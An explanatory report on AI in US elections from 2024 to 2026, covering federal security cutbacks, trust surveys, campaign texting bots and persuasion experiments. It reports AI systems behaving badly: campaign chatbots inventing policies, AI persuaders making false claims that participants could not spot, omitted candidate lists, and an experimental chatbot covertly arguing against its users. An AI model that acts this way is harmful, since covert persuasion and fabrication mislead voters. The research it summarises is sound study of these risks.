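Much of the federal help available in 2024 had gone by then. During the 2024 election, CISA ran a war room where it exchanged intelligence with state and local officials, and it tried to educate the public about foreign disinformation. In 2025 it laid off its election staff, including field workers who inspected election systems, according to Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025). It had no situation room for that November's state and local elections. In all, the administration cut about 1,000 jobs at the agency, roughly a third of its workforce. It also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and another federal centre that had tracked foreign influence operations, according to *Testimony of Lawrence Norden* (2026).

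The government also stopped paying for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given local offices free threat alerts and training. The centre now relies on paid memberships and reaches fewer offices. Congress told the administration in April 2026 to resume the funding. Two senior Democrats complained in a letter of 2 September that the centre had received none of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had set aside (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026).

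The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, defended the cuts. It told NOTUS for *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that CISA's budget under President Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, was not worried about losing federal support. But Brad Raffensperger, his Republican counterpart in Georgia, said his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026.

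CISA returned to election security late, publishing a 13-page plan on 24 September, 40 days before the midterms and more than a month after the date the department had promised. "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort," said Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, in Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. The day before the vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent".

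States replaced some of what they had lost. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms that would try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Its secretary of state, Steve Simon, said the state could replace almost everything except intelligence briefings, which are not something "we can just go to a store and buy." Dozens of states set aside money to stay in the information-sharing networks.

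The Brennan Center surveyed 834 local election officials in January and February 2026, and 75 percent said their state or local government had given them nothing extra to make up for the federal cuts. Sixteen percent were using AI at work, up from 5 percent in 2024. They mostly used it to draft social media posts and make graphics. Nearly half of the officials surveyed wanted government guidance on using AI, and 63 percent worried that it would make their jobs harder or more dangerous.

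Days before the midterms, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a meeting of researchers that a sizeable communication gap remained between AI companies and election officials. Many officials lacked access to useful tools, and those with access often lacked the time or skill to use them well. Bode and Groome report that she also thinks nothing sets out how the two groups should work together. Bringing them together had been one of the main aims of Aspen Digital's initiative.

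The 2026 elections are a weak test of what preparation achieved in 2024. Officials faced better AI with less federal help, and an election security centre reported limited threats on election day, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. But much of the lost help concerned hacking and physical threats, not fakes, and many states had paid for substitutes. Some of the trouble may also have gone unreported, because fewer local offices belonged to the information-sharing centre.

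## What has happened since to trust and to the threats that Aspen Digital foresaw?

Voters had more confidence in the 2024 election than in the 2020 one. In Pew Research Center surveys, 88 percent said officials had run the 2024 election at least somewhat well nationwide, up from 59 percent in 2020. Aspen Digital's recap ends with the hope that AI will strengthen "trust in the electoral process" but includes no measure of trust. Surveys like Pew's are therefore the place to start in judging Schiller's fear that people would stop believing anything they see or hear.

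### Confidence follows the winner

The whole increase came from Donald Trump's voters. After the 2020 election, which Trump lost and was contesting, 21 percent of them thought officials had run it well, compared with 93 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of Trump's supporters expected a well-run election a few weeks before the 2024 vote. Among Kamala Harris's supporters, 90 percent expected a well-run election and 84 percent thought afterwards that it had been one. Trump's victory explains both shifts, as AI did not change enough in those weeks to account for them.

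Opinions about voting by mail swing even more. The table shows the share of each side's voters who were at least somewhat confident that officials had counted mail ballots accurately. The first two rows come from Pew Research Center (2024), and the third comes from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

| Election | Republican voters | Democratic voters |
|---|---|---|
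| 2020, Biden won | 19% | 95% |
| 2024, Trump won | 72% | 78% |
| 2026, Democrats won the midterms | 44% | 94% |

Political scientists call this the winner's effect. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think US elections are fair* reports the same pattern in a survey that followed the same 6,175 adults through the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, so it isn't just a result of pollsters reaching different people each time. But winning can't be the only cause. Republicans took the House of Representatives in 2022, yet only 41 percent of their voters trusted the mail count. What politicians tell their supporters probably matters too. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* attributes part of the shift after 2024 to how public officials talk about elections.

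Before the 2026 midterms, 55 percent of Americans expected a fair and accurate election, the lowest figure since Pew began asking, Baptist News Global reported. Among Democrats, the share fell from 77 percent in 2024 to 58 percent, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People's worries were more specific than the general disbelief that Schiller feared. In a Gallup poll that Semafor's *Midterm election fears run high, poll finds* (2026) describes, nearly seven in ten adults worried that politicians would pressure election officials to change the results. After the midterms, 83 percent of voters thought officials had run them well nationwide, including 97 percent of Democratic voters and 63 percent of Republicans, and 94 percent of all voters said so of their own communities.

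Confidence moved by tens of points with the election result, which suggests that people believe selectively. If fakes had taught people to believe nothing, confidence should have fallen in both parties and stayed low. These surveys test Schiller's fear only indirectly, because someone can trust the vote count and still doubt every video they see. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, speaking to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, blamed politicians as well as technology. He called it "a massive challenge" that the president and the administration were repeating falsehoods about elections.

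### When people call real evidence fake

In the best-known American case of the liar's dividend in 2024, Trump claimed in August that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd waiting for her at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so the claim was easy to disprove. When a politician claims that a secret recording of two people talking is fake, the claim is much harder to disprove because there is no crowd of witnesses.

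Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been effective at stirring up hostility in 2024, had already tested whether such denials work. With Kaylyn Schiff and Natália Bueno, he ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented denials. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who did not, but mainly when people had read about the scandal, and denials did little against video. The false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media. The experiments therefore support the fear of a liar's dividend better than Schiller's broader fear. But the team did this work before convincing AI video was common, and denials may now work better against video.

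In 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported two survey experiments in which warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think that genuine political videos were fake. These results support Aspen Digital's decision not to teach the public to spot deepfakes, but they complicate the argument that warnings kept AI from disrupting the 2024 elections. In its notice for Schiller's autumn panel, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote that media coverage had been "priming Americans to be skeptical of what they see online", which is close to what she had called terrifying in March.

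Schiller sat on the panel with Norden, Arizona's secretary of state Adrian Fontes and the NPR reporter Shannon Bond, but the event page does not record what she said. Her position after the vote has to come from the recap's introduction, which she wrote with Latkowski. It is calmer than her Columbia speech and does not repeat the passage about people who believe nothing. But it is only a few paragraphs introducing an account of a programme, so the omission does not show that she had given up that fear. She and Latkowski also wrote that 2024 had "laid the foundations for the future", so they were not declaring the danger over.

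### How the recap's forecasts turned out

Aspen Digital looked ahead to the 2025 elections in Germany, Canada and Australia and the 2026 US midterms. It predicted that AI content would become cheaper, more sophisticated and harder to detect, that campaigns and hostile actors would experiment more, and that rules and technical safeguards would need to catch up. Aspen Digital gave no quantities or dates, so these predictions would have been difficult to prove wrong.

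In December 2025 the German government publicly accused Russia of trying to influence that year's federal election through a campaign known as Storm-1516, which spread fabricated videos about candidates. The accusation did not include a measured effect on votes.

The evidence that campaigns are experimenting more is clearer and comes mostly from text messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to write in a candidate's style and hold thousands of conversations at once. A person usually writes the first message, and the bot takes over when the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, said the bot answers within 30 seconds "in any language". Aspen Digital had worried that influence operations would gain this ability,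 and two years later companies were selling it to ordinary campaigns.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a West Virginia House seat, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had his team use chatbots to text voters. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster, though nobody knew how many campaigns used it, partly because clients did not want to say they did.

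Rules did lag behind. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a machine, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule, but there was no federal law. A chatbot can also make up a policy, and Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, so it fits poorly into a list of risks that mostly involve a malicious sender.

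### Chatbots as election guides

In its checklists, Aspen Digital asked AI companies to send voters to official sources, but otherwise treated AI mainly as a tool for making false messages. It paid little attention to voters who ask a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. Javaid (2026), in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, found that some voters were doing this before the midterms.

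Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8 percent of 5,273 adults surveyed in October were using chatbots for information about the election, although about half of American adults use them for something. Of that 8 percent, 76 percent had asked about candidates' positions and 71 percent had checked something they heard elsewhere, according to Lee (2026), who describes the same survey in the Korean article *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to decide. Jonathan Nagler of NYU found a similar preference for facts in records of real chatbot conversations, according to Bode and Groome. Between 5 and 18 percent of the queries were political, and far more of those were requests for information than for a judgement.

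The answers had become more accurate, but they could still leave out what voters needed. Lee describes a 2026 audit by States United, a nonprofit that works on election integrity, which found no factual errors in the answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. However, when the auditors asked about candidates for governor, ChatGPT failed to provide the list of candidates 89 percent of the time. If five people are running and a voter sees only two names, the answer contains nothing false, so counting fakes would not detect the omission.

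### What the persuasion experiments found

People also worry that chatbots will change voters' minds by arguing with them. In one experiment before the 2024 US election, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured Harris or Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Researchers ran similar tests before elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in experiments across four countries.

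Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including experts. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, the AI models raised agreement by about 14 points, ordinary participants who tried to persuade others by 4.7, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics, researched them for hours and could win £1,000.

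The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human. A campaign that wanted its bot to pass for a person would therefore have to give up most of the bot's advantage over a skilled debater, though it would still save on wages.

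Surprisingly, false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. This finding is worse for elections than the 14 points, because it means a campaign can lie without becoming less persuasive in the conversation itself. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning helps people resist, which may be a partial remedy. The earlier deepfake warnings made people doubt genuine videos, so it is important to find out whether this one also makes them reject sound arguments.

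The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI had persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group gave, compared with about 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But the effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have less time to fade before the vote.

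### Why this need not change an election

All these participants had agreed to a conversation, usually for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified version followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

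The covert chatbot could argue only when its user mentioned the policy, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. A one-point effect could matter if a company with hundreds of millions of users slanted every conversation before a close vote, but even that is speculative because the experiment covered one policy, not a choice between candidates.

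Campaign bots are a harder case because they contact voters first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies mostly measure the second step. On the first, Marty Santalucia, whose company sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts.

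At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 voters, between 500 and 2,000 would have a long conversation with the bot. If one in twenty of those then changed their vote, the campaign would gain 25 to 100 votes. That assumption is generous, because many people who reply already support the candidate. A gain of that size could decide a county race, where Lawson thought the danger was greatest, but very few statewide races. A rival campaign can also buy the same software.

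Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change their vote, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on both attitudes and behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two do not necessarily go together, so nobody can convert 14 points on a policy scale into a share of the vote. Voters may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked American and British respondents to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their mind, and reported a penalty both for persuading and for using AI.

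Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues only that turning this power into real influence may be difficult. Simon's claim fits the evidence better. The experiments give good reasons to expect small effects, but campaigns keep their use of these bots quiet, so outsiders would struggle to detect an effect if there were one.
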